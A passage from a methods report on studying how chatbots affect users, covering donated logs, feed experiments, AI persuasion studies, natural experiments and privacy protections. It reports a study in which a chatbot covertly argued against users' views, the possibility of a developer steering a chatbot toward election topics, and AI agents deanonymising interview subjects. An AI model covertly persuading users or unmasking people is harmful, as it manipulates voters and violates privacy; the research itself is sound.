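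In the largest project, Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, an American panel shared its ChatGPT conversations for a year. Politics, government or law came up in 7.8% of the conversations, and 47% of panelists had at least one such conversation. More than half of those conversations concerned the person's own taxes, benefits, papers or legal situation.

| Study | Donors | Records |
|---|---|---|
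| *Bowling with ChatGPT* | 300 in the US and four EU countries | 138,000 conversations, December 2022 to January 2026 |
| *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* | 1,252 in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria | 203,000 conversations, up to February 2026 |
| Rutgers University | 73,852 in the US | 3.4 million conversations, July 2025 to June 2026 |

Rutgers University also reports that people reacted to ChatGPT's answers in only 19% of political conversations, and asked for evidence in 0.22%. A user who types nothing after an answer may have believed it, doubted it, or checked it elsewhere, and the log looks the same in each case. These figures therefore can't show whether users accept what ChatGPT tells them about politics.

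All these donors are volunteers, so none of the groups is a random sample of chatbot users, however large. The problem is worse when people donate single conversations instead of whole histories, because they can pick the most dramatic ones or leave out the most painful. *When Chatbots Accommodate* started with 553 transcripts that Replika and Character.AI users had chosen to share, and kept 145 after removing fictional role-play and very short chats.

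### Heavy users, light users and weighting

Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot, 200 of them heavily, and researchers want to know how many discussed the election candidates with it. Half of the heavy users and a tenth of the light users did, for a total of 180 people, or 18%. If 30% of heavy users and 10% of light users donate their data, the researchers will have 60 heavy donors, 30 of whom discussed the candidates, and 80 light donors, 8 of whom did. They will find that 38 of the 140 donors, or 27%, discussed the candidates.

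The researchers can fix this by letting each donor count for the number of users she represents, which is one divided by her group's donation rate. Let Y_i be 1 if donor i discussed the candidates and 0 if she didn't, and let π_i be her probability of donating:

Weighted average = Σ (Y_i / π_i) / Σ (1 / π_i) = (30/0.3 + 8/0.1) / (60/0.3 + 80/0.1) = 180 / 1,000 = 18%

Weighting the donors reduces precision a little, since the 140 weighted donors are about as informative as 115 unweighted ones. The researchers also have to know what share of the chatbot's users are heavy users. The developer has the best figures, though a good survey of the public can provide an estimate.

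Now suppose that people who discussed the candidates are less willing to donate because they consider their politics private. Among heavy users, 20% of those who discussed the candidates donate, compared with 40% of the rest. Among light users, the rates are 5% and about 10.6%. The researchers still get 60 heavy donors and 80 light ones, so everything looks as it did before. But only 20 of the heavy donors and 4 of the light ones discussed the candidates:

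Weighted average = (20/0.3 + 4/0.1) / 1,000 ≈ 10.7%

The unweighted average, 17%, happens to be much closer to the truth. Weighting corrected for how much people used the chatbot, but whether people donated also depended on what the researchers wanted to measure. The researchers could not detect this from the donated files.

Donated data can also overrepresent people who have been harmed. If a chatbot has harmed 1% of its users, and half of those users donate their conversations compared with 10% of everyone else, then harmed users will make up 4.8% of donors. Researchers could learn a lot from their conversations about how such harm develops, but couldn't use them to estimate how common it is.

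The best protection against bias from refusals is to ask everyone about their politics or loneliness before inviting them to donate. Researchers can then check whether lonelier or more partisan people refuse more often, and use the answers to weight the donors' data. *Bowling with ChatGPT* surveyed people only after they had donated, so it could not compare donors with people who refused.

The Center for Humane Technology wants data donation on a much larger scale and points to UK Biobank, which follows the health of half a million volunteers. Its size is encouraging, but it also shows the risk of selection bias, since only about one in twenty of the people invited joined, and they were healthier than the general population.

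### WildChat and other public collections

WildChat's creators offered free access to OpenAI's models through their own website, on condition that users let them collect and release the conversations. The collection now covers April 2023 to July 2025. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) reports that each conversation comes with details including the model, the time, the user's country and state, and a scrambled version of the user's IP address. Anyone can read the text, so Anthropic's partners could test their questions on it.

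WildChat contains 4.7 million conversations, more than any of the donation studies above, but many of them do not reflect ordinary use. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) removed duplicates, non-English conversations and conversations from an earlier release, which left about 1,017,000. Filtering out frequently repeated phrases reduced these to 248,000. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found large spikes in daily conversations and IP addresses late in the period. A researcher counting political messages by day could mistake such a spike for a surge of public interest.

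Individual users are also hard to follow. WildChat's users had no accounts, so researchers treat each scrambled IP address as one person, although an office may share an address and one person may use several. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* excluded 3,099 addresses that looked shared or implausibly active, which removed 677,000 conversations.

*Bowling with ChatGPT* found that nearly 95% of WildChat's 2.6 million "users" had only one conversation, and only 837 met the study's requirement of 100 conversations over 90 days. Even among 300 of those 837, conversations averaged 2.6 exchanges, compared with 6.0 among people who had donated their ChatGPT histories. WildChat is therefore a poor guide to how someone's relationship with a chatbot develops over months, which is what matters most for loneliness and probably for political opinions.

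Its users were unusual too. The site was on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing machine learning models, so *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) infers that they were probably more technical than average. They also didn't need an OpenAI account, which may have attracted people who didn't want certain requests linked to their own. About a third of the conversations contain material that WildChat's creators classified as toxic. The standard public version leaves these out, so a study of harassment that used it would miss many relevant conversations.

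Other collections select people differently. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a website where visitors could try out and compare models in 2023, so many of its users were testing chatbots rather than relying on them. ShareChat contains 143,000 conversations that users of five commercial chatbots made public through links, according to *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026). Zu rightly treats ShareChat as evidence about conversations people chose to publish, not about ordinary private use, since people probably publish a chat because they found it funny, impressive or alarming.

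The AI Observatory, a project led by researchers from Stanford and MIT, pools seven existing datasets. Guo reports in *We still don't know how people are really using AI* that the Observatory contains 24,521 conversations between 5,000 users and 52 models from 2023 to 2025. The project is meant to provide an independent check on what companies publish about their own products, and it covers many more models than any one company's report. But pooling seven groups of volunteers doesn't produce a random sample. If a sensitive topic is more common in the Observatory's data than in Anthropic's reports, Anthropic may have undercounted it, or Claude may have different users. The Observatory also has only about five conversations per person.

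### Terms of service, threats and other people's details

*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of five AI companies in November 2025 and found that they differed widely, were often vague, and changed at unpredictable times. A company can't use its terms to cancel users' legal right to a copy of their data, so terms are less of a threat to donated exports than to browser extensions that collect chats automatically.

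The terms may also affect how researchers analyse the chats. Davidson and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI forbid using their models to track someone's emotional state or build systems that infer emotions. The companies presumably had surveillance in mind, but a researcher can't be sure she is allowed to use Claude to label donated chats for signs of loneliness.

Facebook's action against New York University's Ad Observer was not an isolated case. AlgorithmWatch studied Instagram's feed through a browser extension that volunteers installed. It closed the project in July 2021 after what it understood as a threat of legal action from Facebook. Facebook denied that it had intended to sue, but a small nonprofit may be unable to afford the risk of a lawsuit.

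A company can also disrupt a study without meaning to. The GDPR does not require OpenAI to keep the layout of its export the same. If the company renamed or moved a field, the researchers' software might reject new files or read only part of them without anyone noticing. An unnoticed partial read is more dangerous because the missing data could look like a change in how people use ChatGPT. Researchers can catch most of these problems by exporting data from their own accounts every week and checking the results.

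Donated chats also contain details about people who never agreed to take part. A user may paste in a friend's messages to ask how to reply, but the user's consent doesn't cover the friend. Automatic removal helps only with details the software recognises. These concerns lead researchers to restrict access to donated files and eventually delete them. The files from *Bowling with ChatGPT* will be deleted within three years of the project's end, and after that nobody will be able to check its results against the original conversations.

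### When donated logs can show an effect

Even complete histories from a representative group would only describe how people use a chatbot. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, the share of conversations in which people followed at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions rose from about 11% to almost 50% after the release of GPT-4o. The new model may have pushed suggestions more, but the donors had also had more time to get used to ChatGPT. A longer conversation also gives people more chances to follow at least one suggestion, even if the model makes suggestions no more often than before.

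To estimate an effect, researchers need a comparison from outside the donated logs. For example, they could pay a randomly chosen half of a panel to give up ChatGPT before an election, then use donated logs to check who stopped and what the chatbot told those who kept using it. They should still compare the political views of everyone assigned to either group, including people who didn't donate. People who were paid to stop but secretly kept using ChatGPT have a reason to withhold their logs, so comparing only donors would reintroduce confounding.

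A sharp change in the product can sometimes replace random assignment. When Google removed two of its three Gemini models from free accounts on 9 October 2026, paying users were not affected. Researchers who already had a panel of Gemini users could have compared how the two groups' views changed between September and November:

Estimated effect = change among free users − change among paying users

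If support for the Democratic candidate had risen by 3 points among free users and by 1 point among paying users, the estimate would be 2 points. This is correct only if the two groups would otherwise have moved by the same amount. That is doubtful in the last month of a campaign, because paying users are probably richer and may respond differently to the news. Surveys from earlier months would show whether the groups had been moving together. The donated logs would show whether free users who never discussed politics with Gemini moved as far as those who did. If they did, the loss of the two models would be an unlikely explanation for the difference between free and paying users.

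The panel has to start answering surveys before the change happens, because people can't reliably report last year's opinions, even though they can donate last year's conversations at any time. The panel also has to be large. With 300 donors split evenly between the two groups, the minimum detectable effect is 0.32 standard deviations, more than five times the effect of leaving Facebook for six weeks. With the 65,689 adults in Rutgers University's figures, it would be 0.022, or a shift of about one percentage point in an evenly divided vote.

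## Running an experiment without the developer's cooperation

People who donate their logs chose how to use a chatbot, so a fair comparison requires researchers to change what some people use and leave others alone. They can do this without the developer's permission by paying people to change a setting, or to stop or start using a product. They can also alter what appears on the screen with a browser extension, or build their own chatbot on a company's commercial model. Each of these designs is further from ordinary use of the real product than the one before. Outages, bans and staggered launches let researchers study ordinary use, but researchers don't control who loses or gains access.

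| Design | What researchers randomise | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Pay people to change a setting | The setting they ask each person to use | How much people really used it, and what the company changed meanwhile |
| Pay people to stop or start | The offer of money | What people used instead |
| Alter the screen with a browser extension | What appears in the browser, or in what order | What the same people saw on their phones |
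| Build a substitute chatbot | The instructions to the model | How people would use and trust the real product |
| Use an outage, ban or staggered launch | Nothing | What else changed at the same time, and often who was using the product |

### Changing a setting: the X feed experiment

In 2023, X let users choose between two feeds. The default, "For you", used an algorithm to select and order posts, including many from accounts the user didn't follow. "Following" showed posts from accounts the user followed, newest first. Because anyone could switch, Gauthier and colleagues could experiment on X's real algorithm without involving the company.

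The polling firm YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of the two feeds and offered each person $2.50 for staying on it and returning for a second survey. (Paying people to change a setting is much cheaper than paying them to leave a platform. Meta had paid people $150 to leave Facebook for six weeks.) Of the 6,043 people who finished the first survey in July, 4,965 finished the second, about seven weeks later on average.

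In the second survey, 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. Some had also run a browser extension that recorded their setting, and 89% of these participants were on their assigned feed. The extension worked only on desktop computers, and people willing to install it may have been more conscientious than the rest.

Before the study, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers switched the algorithm off for about half of the first group and on for about half of the second, which gave them two experiments.

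Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithm moved people's views to the right. On an index of all the questions about policy and current political news, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.21. For example, 25% of the people who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who kept the chronological feed. Those who switched were also 7 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Partisanship and affective polarisation did not detectably change.

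Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these attitudes. The estimate for the same index was 0.017, and its p-value implies an interval from about −0.03 to 0.06. If switching off had undone the effect of switching on, the estimate should have been around −0.12, far outside that interval.

The positive result is less certain because it comes from the 1,206 people who began on the chronological feed. Its confidence interval implies a standard error of about 0.043 and a minimum detectable effect of 0.12, the same as the estimate. If the true effect were half as large, the study would have had less than a 30% chance of detecting it, and any significant estimate in the expected direction would have been at least 40% too high. The true effect may therefore be smaller than 0.12. But views on several subjects shifted in the same direction, and people's behaviour on X also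 changed, so the result is less likely to be due to chance alone.

### What the asymmetry implies for Facebook

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Compared with the chronological feed, X's algorithm showed people about 20% more conservative posts, 27% more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organisations. People who switched to the algorithm began following more conservative activists, whose posts then also appeared in their chronological feeds. The share of posts from conservative accounts in those feeds was 9 percentage points higher than for people who had never switched. People who switched the algorithm off did not significantly change whom they followed, and much of its influence on their feeds therefore remained.

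In Meta's 2020 experiment, a chronological feed had no detectable effect on political attitudes, possibly because years on Facebook had already shaped them. The X experiment suggests how that could happen. Facebook's algorithm may have influenced which Pages people followed and which groups they joined long before the researchers removed it. If so, removing it for three months would reveal little about its original effect.

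Self-selection could also explain the asymmetry. The two groups on X had chosen their own feeds, and those on the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in news. Weighting the groups to match on such characteristics did not remove the asymmetry, but it can't adjust for traits nobody measured. People who deliberately avoid an algorithm may react to it more strongly than people who accept the default.

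X in 2023 also differed from Facebook in 2020. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi attributes the different results mainly to how the platforms work. He considers the results complementary, and argues that X's algorithm promotes whatever attracts attention, which at the time happened to be conservative content. Facebook users were also in the middle of a presidential campaign, when political opinions may be harder to change.

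The two studies may not conflict. Neither found an effect on affective polarisation, and the X study found effects on opinions about current events such as the war in Ukraine. An algorithm can move some people's opinions to the right without making them dislike the other party more.

The asymmetry casts doubt on treating Facebook's null result as proof that its algorithm never mattered, but it doesn't show that the algorithm did. Roland Hodler's university reports that the asymmetry was very surprising at first (University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026)), so the researchers probably developed their explanation after seeing the results. They could test it by switching chronological users to the algorithm for seven weeks and then switching a random half of them back. If the accounts people follow explain the asymmetry, switching back should not change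 their views.

### Paying people to stop or start

Outside researchers can randomise only the settings a company offers, and few of a chatbot's settings have an obvious connection with politics. They can instead pay a random group to stop using the chatbot, as in the Facebook deactivation studies, but they then have to decide what counts as stopping. A voter who gives up ChatGPT can still ask Gemini, and she will see Google's AI summaries above her search results even if she doesn't want them. Asking participants to give up every chatbot would let researchers measure a more useful effect, but fewer people would agree and compliance would be harder to check.

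The people who depend most on a chatbot are the most likely to refuse to give it up for an experiment, as METR found with programmers. Higher payments would recruit more of them, but people who receive a large sum for abstaining may guess what the researchers hope to find.

Paying people to start using a chatbot avoids the lingering influence of earlier conversations, because new users haven't had any. Starting and stopping apparently had different effects on X. If the same is true of chatbots, the effect of starting is closer to what most people mean when they ask how chatbots affect voters. But chatbots have more than a billion users, so the remaining non-users are an unusual group, much like the minority on X who had avoided the algorithm.

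A more practical option is to recruit people who already have a chatbot but don't use it for politics, and pay a random half to ask it about their ballot. The researchers would learn how these conversations affect people who would not otherwise have had them, but voters who seek political advice unprompted might respond differently.

### Altering the screen: hostile posts on X

Researchers can use a browser extension to change how a product appears on a participant's computer. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used one to rerank X's feed. *Science* published the study in 2025. When a participant opened X, the extension sent the posts to the researchers' server, where a language model checked them for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, such as support for political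 violence. A post counted as hostile if it contained at least four. The server then reordered the feed, which took about three seconds.

The study took place in summer 2024 and lasted ten days, with no changes to participants' feeds for the first three. One experiment, with 727 people, moved hostile posts far down the feed and cut participants' exposure to them by 91%. The other, with 529 people, inserted about 11 extra hostile posts a day. The researchers had to take these from other participants' feeds because they didn't have access to all of X's posts. Each experiment had a control group that used the same extension with an unaltered feed.

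Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group (interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder (interval −4.79 to −0.17). Piccardi and colleagues equate each change with about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan animosity. Changes in anger and sadness appeared in short surveys inside the feed but had faded by the final survey.

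Each result is barely significant on its own. The intervals imply minimum detectable effects of about 2.8 and 3.3 degrees, larger than the effects the researchers found. They had planned for more precision based on a 70-person pilot. But the two experiments used different people, and their results point in opposite directions, as expected if hostile posts have an effect. If such posts had no effect, combined evidence this strong would arise by chance only about three times in 1,000.

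This experiment tested the effect of hostile content more directly than Meta's did. Piccardi and colleagues targeted the hostile content itself, whereas removing posts from like-minded sources takes away friendly posts too. They also avoided the main weakness of paid abstention, which is that participants know what has changed, since 74% of their participants reported noticing no effect on their experience of X.

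The extension could only change what people saw in Chrome or Edge on a computer, so the researchers asked participants to use X only through the website, which is not how most people normally use it. They admitted only Democrats and Republicans whose feeds were at least 5% political. They measured the final outcomes the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long the change in feelings lasted.

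An extension could also alter a chatbot by adding an instruction, such as a request to present both sides, to a random half of users' questions, or by hiding answers about candidates. That would bring researchers close to randomising versions of ChatGPT in real use. The extension would have the same gaps and legal risks as one that records chats.

### Building a substitute chatbot

Most experiments on chatbots and politics have used substitutes for the developer's own product. Researchers rent access to a commercial model, write its instructions and offer it through their own website. This lets them control exactly what differs between the groups and record every conversation.

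In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) used this approach to compare AI with skilled human persuaders. They ran four experiments with 6,923 participants between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or a model such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and rated it again. The researchers had told the models to persuade by providing information. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

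The models moved people's opinions by about 13 points. Champion debaters, who had chosen the topics and prepared for hours, moved them by 8, and professional canvassers by 7. The models' advantage seems to come from how much information they supply. When the researchers limited a model to messages of human length, sent at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, whether or not the claims were accurate.

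When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after one month. If the newer models' effects fade at a similar rate, a conversation in early October could still matter on election day, but one in January would matter much less.

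Even a lasting change of opinion does not necessarily change what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI increased petition signing and donations, but it found no evidence that these effects were correlated with the effects on attitudes. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI raised more than three times as much extra money as the canvassers in real donations to Save the Children. About four and a half months later, they could no longer detect an effect on a new donation decision.

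Other researchers can't read most of these conversations. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that funded the work, doesn't let transcripts leave the institute, because they often contain personal data and others could use them to train more persuasive models. Developers give much the same reasons for withholding their logs. The team did release 24 examples and the data behind its results.

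### Eight weeks of covert argument

Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to discuss politics with a model that tried to persuade them from the start. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to everyday use. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks and randomly divided them into three groups. The first group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second group had an ordinary chatbot, and the third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

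The covert arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36, equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, since chatbots can't make users sit through an attempt to persuade them.

The contrast is convincing, but the estimate of the small effect is less precise than it may appear. If the three groups were equal in size, the minimum detectable effect between any two was about 0.12, or 0.07 if people's answers before and after correlated at 0.8. The true effect of the covert arguments could therefore be anywhere from zero to more than twice the estimate, though still at most about a third of the open conversation's effect. The open conversation also came at the end of the study, so its effect probably had little time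 to fade.

What the small effect means depends on how often the topic came up. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, distinguish two steps in persuasion: a person has to receive a message and then accept it. For the covert chatbot,

Average effect = share of people who receive the arguments × average effect on those people

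An average of 0.034 could mean that everyone heard the arguments and barely moved, or that a tenth of the participants heard them and moved by 0.34, nearly as much as in the open conversation. The average is the right measure of how much public opinion shifted during those eight weeks. But in the second case, covert persuasion would become much more powerful if the policy were in the news and everybody asked about it. A developer that wanted to influence an election could also instruct its chatbot to raise the subject.

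The participants' chatbot argued against each person's existing view, so it pushed people in different directions, whereas a deployed chatbot with a consistent slant would push everyone the same way. If votes moved as much as views on the policy did, even a one-point shift towards a single candidate could decide a close election.

### What a substitute says about the deployed product

A persuasion experiment with a substitute measures how persuasive a model can be when told to persuade. The result is directly relevant to a campaign that wants to build a persuasive chatbot, but less relevant to ChatGPT, whose ordinary users mostly want information or help with a task.

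*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models instructed to argue for a side with models given no such instructions. The instructed models clearly moved people's opinions. The researchers found no effect for the others, and the interval around their estimate excluded the smallest effect they had said in advance would matter. Hackenburg and colleagues cite other work in which ordinary political conversations with chatbots did shift people's views, so the question isn't settled.

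The answer may also depend on the model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* compared seven models and found Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. A researcher who builds her substitute on Claude therefore can't assume her results apply to Grok. She can't fully reproduce the deployed Claude either, because the product has the company's hidden instructions and may remember a user's earlier conversations. Her participants also know they are using a research tool, and they may trust it more or less than an assistant they have used for two years, which most of them will keep using during the study.

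*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), an essay on the online forum LessWrong, argues that the persuasion found in studies has not appeared in the real world, even though campaigns and intelligence agencies have access to the technology. The absence of visible cases is weak evidence, since outsiders can't see chatbot conversations and a shift of one or two points would be hard to notice in an election result. The experiment by Velez and colleagues is better evidence for the same conclusion.

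Researchers can make a substitute chatbot more informative by asking the real one the same political questions from many accounts, then instructing their own model to answer similarly. They would learn how answers like ChatGPT's affect voters, but would still need logs or donated conversations to find out how many voters ask such questions.

### Natural experiments: Italy's ChatGPT ban

Sometimes a government or an accident changes who has access to a chatbot. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI restored access about four weeks later. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) used the ban to study programmers. It compared the change in activity among GitHub users in Italy with the change in Austria, France and Spain, using the public records of more than 36,000 users across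 the four countries. To avoid the Easter holiday, it covered only the four working days from 27 to 30 March and the four from 3 to 6 April.

Overall, the ban had no significant effect on how much Italian programmers produced. Among those with newer accounts, whom the researchers treated as less experienced, the chance of producing anything on a given day rose by about 2 percentage points, from a base of 23%. Project owners also accepted more of their proposed changes. Experienced programmers closed slightly fewer reported problems. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving less experienced programmers faulty code that they struggled to correct.

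This is correct only if Italians' activity would otherwise have changed as much as everyone else's. The researchers tested that assumption in several ways:

- They looked for a difference in trends before the ban and found no significant one, though four days is a short period in which to detect it.
- They pretended that the ban had started a week earlier, and then that it had started before Easter 2022. Neither false date produced the same pattern.
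- They removed each comparison country in turn, and the results held.

These checks make a seasonal explanation less likely, but there are still reasons to doubt the estimate. GitHub's records don't show who used ChatGPT. If a quarter of the less experienced Italians lost it, an average rise of 2 points would require a rise of about 8 points among them, from 23% to 31%. That is a large effect for four days without a four-month-old chatbot. Google searches for VPNs, which hide a user's location, also jumped after the ban, so many people may have kept access. Kreitmeir and Raschky argue that the true effect is therefore larger than their estimate. That follows if the estimate is right, but it also means that the people who did lose access must have been affected even more, which is harder to believe.

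The margins of error are probably also too narrow. They account for differences between individual programmers, but the ban affected all of Italy at once, and anything else that happened there that week would have affected thousands of participants together. For calculating the margins of error, the study therefore has only one treated country and three comparison countries, regardless of how many programmers it includes.

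The conclusion also depended on which outcome the researchers measured. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, reported that Italians released less software in the first two working days of the ban. Its readers would have concluded that losing ChatGPT hurt productivity, whereas the later version would have led them to conclude that the loss helped some people. Registering an analysis in advance is difficult but especially valuable when researchers could otherwise choose among many outcomes after the event.

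*Beyond Code* (2025) studied the same ban with France or Portugal as the comparison, and included the weeks after access returned. Those weeks help show whether the ban caused a change, because an effect of the ban should disappear or reverse when it ends, whereas an unrelated trend would probably continue. The researchers warn that GitHub users may differ between the countries.

Unlike the designs with individual volunteers, a national ban also takes the chatbot away from people's friends and colleagues, so its effects include those that pass from person to person. But people can replace a banned chatbot more easily now than in 2023, when Claude and Google's Bard had only just launched, so a study of a ChatGPT ban in 2026 would mostly measure the effect of moving to a rival.

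Outages happen more often than bans, and their technical causes have little to do with users' politics. They usually last only hours, which is long enough to see whether people turn to a search engine but probably too short to change their opinion of a candidate. Staggered launches create longer differences in access. If a company releases a feature in one country months before another, researchers can compare the two countries, though the company may have chosen the first because it expected the feature to do well there. A release to randomly chosen accounts would be much better, provided outsiders can find out which accounts got the feature.

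GitHub happened to record programmers' daily activity before and after the ban, but nobody keeps a similar public record of what voters think. To study the political effects of the next ban or staggered launch, researchers would again need a survey panel that was already running.

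## Protecting users' privacy without spoiling the estimate

Researchers who want to know how a chatbot affected voters usually have to match survey answers to the developer's records, which include some of the most private things people write. The developer can protect users' privacy by releasing figures only for large groups, adding random noise to the figures, or having researchers work in a secure room. The first two methods can distort the estimate, while secure rooms mostly slow the research down.

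### Why conversations are hard to anonymise

Even clicks and ratings can identify people. Researchers have matched anonymised Netflix ratings to public reviews on the film site IMDb, and journalists identified a woman from search logs that AOL released in 2006. But a company can delete the names, round the ages and merge the postcodes in a table of clicks, and the table will still be useful. Conversations are harder to anonymise because the identifying details are part of the text that researchers want to study. If a voter asks how a candidate's plans would affect her bakery, her son's disability payments and the bridge near her house, her neighbours would recognise her even without her name.

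AI has made it easier to identify people from anonymised text. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 anonymised interviews with professionals about how they use AI. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) examined 24 of the interviews with scientists and found that widely available AI models with web search could link six of them to specific publications. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) extended the search to all 1,250 and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. If chatbot conversations were equally identifiable, strangers could trace about 34,000 conversations in a release of a million back to the people who had them.

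Wen and Li also generated 822 artificial interviews from public information about real people, so they could check the models' answers. The best models named the right person in almost half of them. Masking names and other specific references didn't help much. In a sample of interviews where models had identified the person, at least one model still did so in 85% after the masking. These people had all introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to pages about themselves, so they were easier to find than most chatbot users.

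### Minimum group sizes

The simplest protection is to leave out small groups, as Anthropic's research tool does. Someone who reads that 5,000 people asked Claude about bankruptcy can't tell whether her neighbour was one of them.

For its 2026 pilot with outside researchers, Anthropic wrote a threat model, a description of the attacks the protections must withstand. It covers attempts to link a named person to their use of Claude, to learn a sensitive fact about someone, or to expose a small group or an organisation. The imagined attacker is an outsider with access to everything Anthropic has published, the public web, and the most capable AI models. An attack can succeed without identifying anyone by name. Narrowing down the people in a cluster to twenty real individuals would do little harm if the cluster were about swimming, but a lot if it were about leaving a partner.

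Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London the threat model, the pilot's clusters and $1,000 in Claude credits. In two weeks, the specialists could not identify any user or find any breach of the threat model. They linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description contained phrases unique to that software. This didn't reveal who had used it, but Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially and to run the auditors' method on future releases itself.

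The auditors worked from finished clusters, so we can infer little from their result about an attacker who plants conversations in the data beforehand. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested that attack on a local copy of the tool, using public chats and invented medical conversations. With 1,000 chats and Claude models, the attack recovered the target's illness in 39% of cases, compared with 22% for guessing from the few facts the attacker already had. With 100,000 chats, it still extracted the illness for 2% of the targets, and was correct every time.

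Anthropic considers such an attack impractical because it announces a study's dates only afterwards and draws a random sample from a huge number of conversations. Annamalai and colleagues point out that the outside researchers and their acquaintances may know the design in advance. Anthropic's argument is convincing for a pilot with three trusted groups, but less so for a programme with hundreds. (Kairouz works at Google and helped to develop a competing system.)

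### How minimum sizes hide rare harms

Minimum cluster sizes distort estimates of common uses only slightly. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025) found that each occupation's share of Claude use was similar whether it was estimated from broad clusters or from individual conversations.

A minimum count for publication can hide increases in rare harms. Suppose Anthropic gives a new model to a random half of its users and samples 125,000 conversations from each half, all from different people. The old model encourages a user's delusions in 25 conversations and the new one in 75. The difference of 50 is five times its standard error, which is strong evidence that the new model is more harmful. But if the minimum is 100, readers see neither count. If it is 50, they see 75 for the new model and a blank for the old one, so they can't tell whether the harm rose by half or rose from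 zero. Anthropic sensibly plans to raise the minimum to protect privacy, but this makes the problem worse.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the tool is not useful for finding rare patterns, even very consequential ones. Anthropic's safety staff run it without the minimums when they look for abuse, and they can trace the results to individual accounts. The company can therefore look for the harms that outsiders' results leave out. It could also run the tool this way to answer an outside group's question and release only the two totals.

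Publishing exact small counts carries some privacy risk, and omitting them doesn't always remove it. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. Readers can infer that the one remaining conversation shows high frustration, even if the table omits that row.

A minimum can also bias the published figures. Facebook's URLs dataset, which included only links with at least about 100 public shares, exaggerated the proportion of fake news. Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2021), in *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, found out why by looking up links from an independent panel in Facebook's data. The dataset contained 84% of the panel's fake news links, 50% of its other news links and only 23% of the rest. If an experiment tested a new feature that made people share more publicly, more links would pass the minimum,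 and people would seem to be reading more news even if they weren't. Allen and colleagues would rather drop the minimum and rely on noise. Where a link itself might be private, they suggest publishing only the name of the website.

### Adding noise

Differential privacy means adding enough random noise that the published results would be almost as likely without any one person's data. Kifer, Messing and colleagues (2020), in *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems*, give the formal definition. Let D and D′ be datasets that differ only by one user's records, and let M be the procedure that produces the results. For any set of possible results S,

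Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here ε limits how much one person's data can change the probability of a result, and δ is a very small allowance for exceptions. If δ is zero, adding a voter's conversations can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5% when ε is 0.1, and can multiply it by at most about 2.7 when ε is 1. This guarantee holds whatever else an attacker knows, even if she has planted conversations in the data.

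A common way to protect a count is

Published count = true count + Laplace noise with scale Δ/ε

Laplace noise is random and centred on zero. Δ is the most that one person can add to the count. If each person counts once and ε is 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4. The company could then publish the 25 and 75 harmful conversations as, say, 26 and 74, and the difference would still be nearly five standard errors. So noise can protect users' privacy without hiding a rare harm. But if one person could contribute as many as 50 conversations, the noise would have to be 50 times larger and would obscure both counts. For rare harms, counting people is therefore better than counting conversations.

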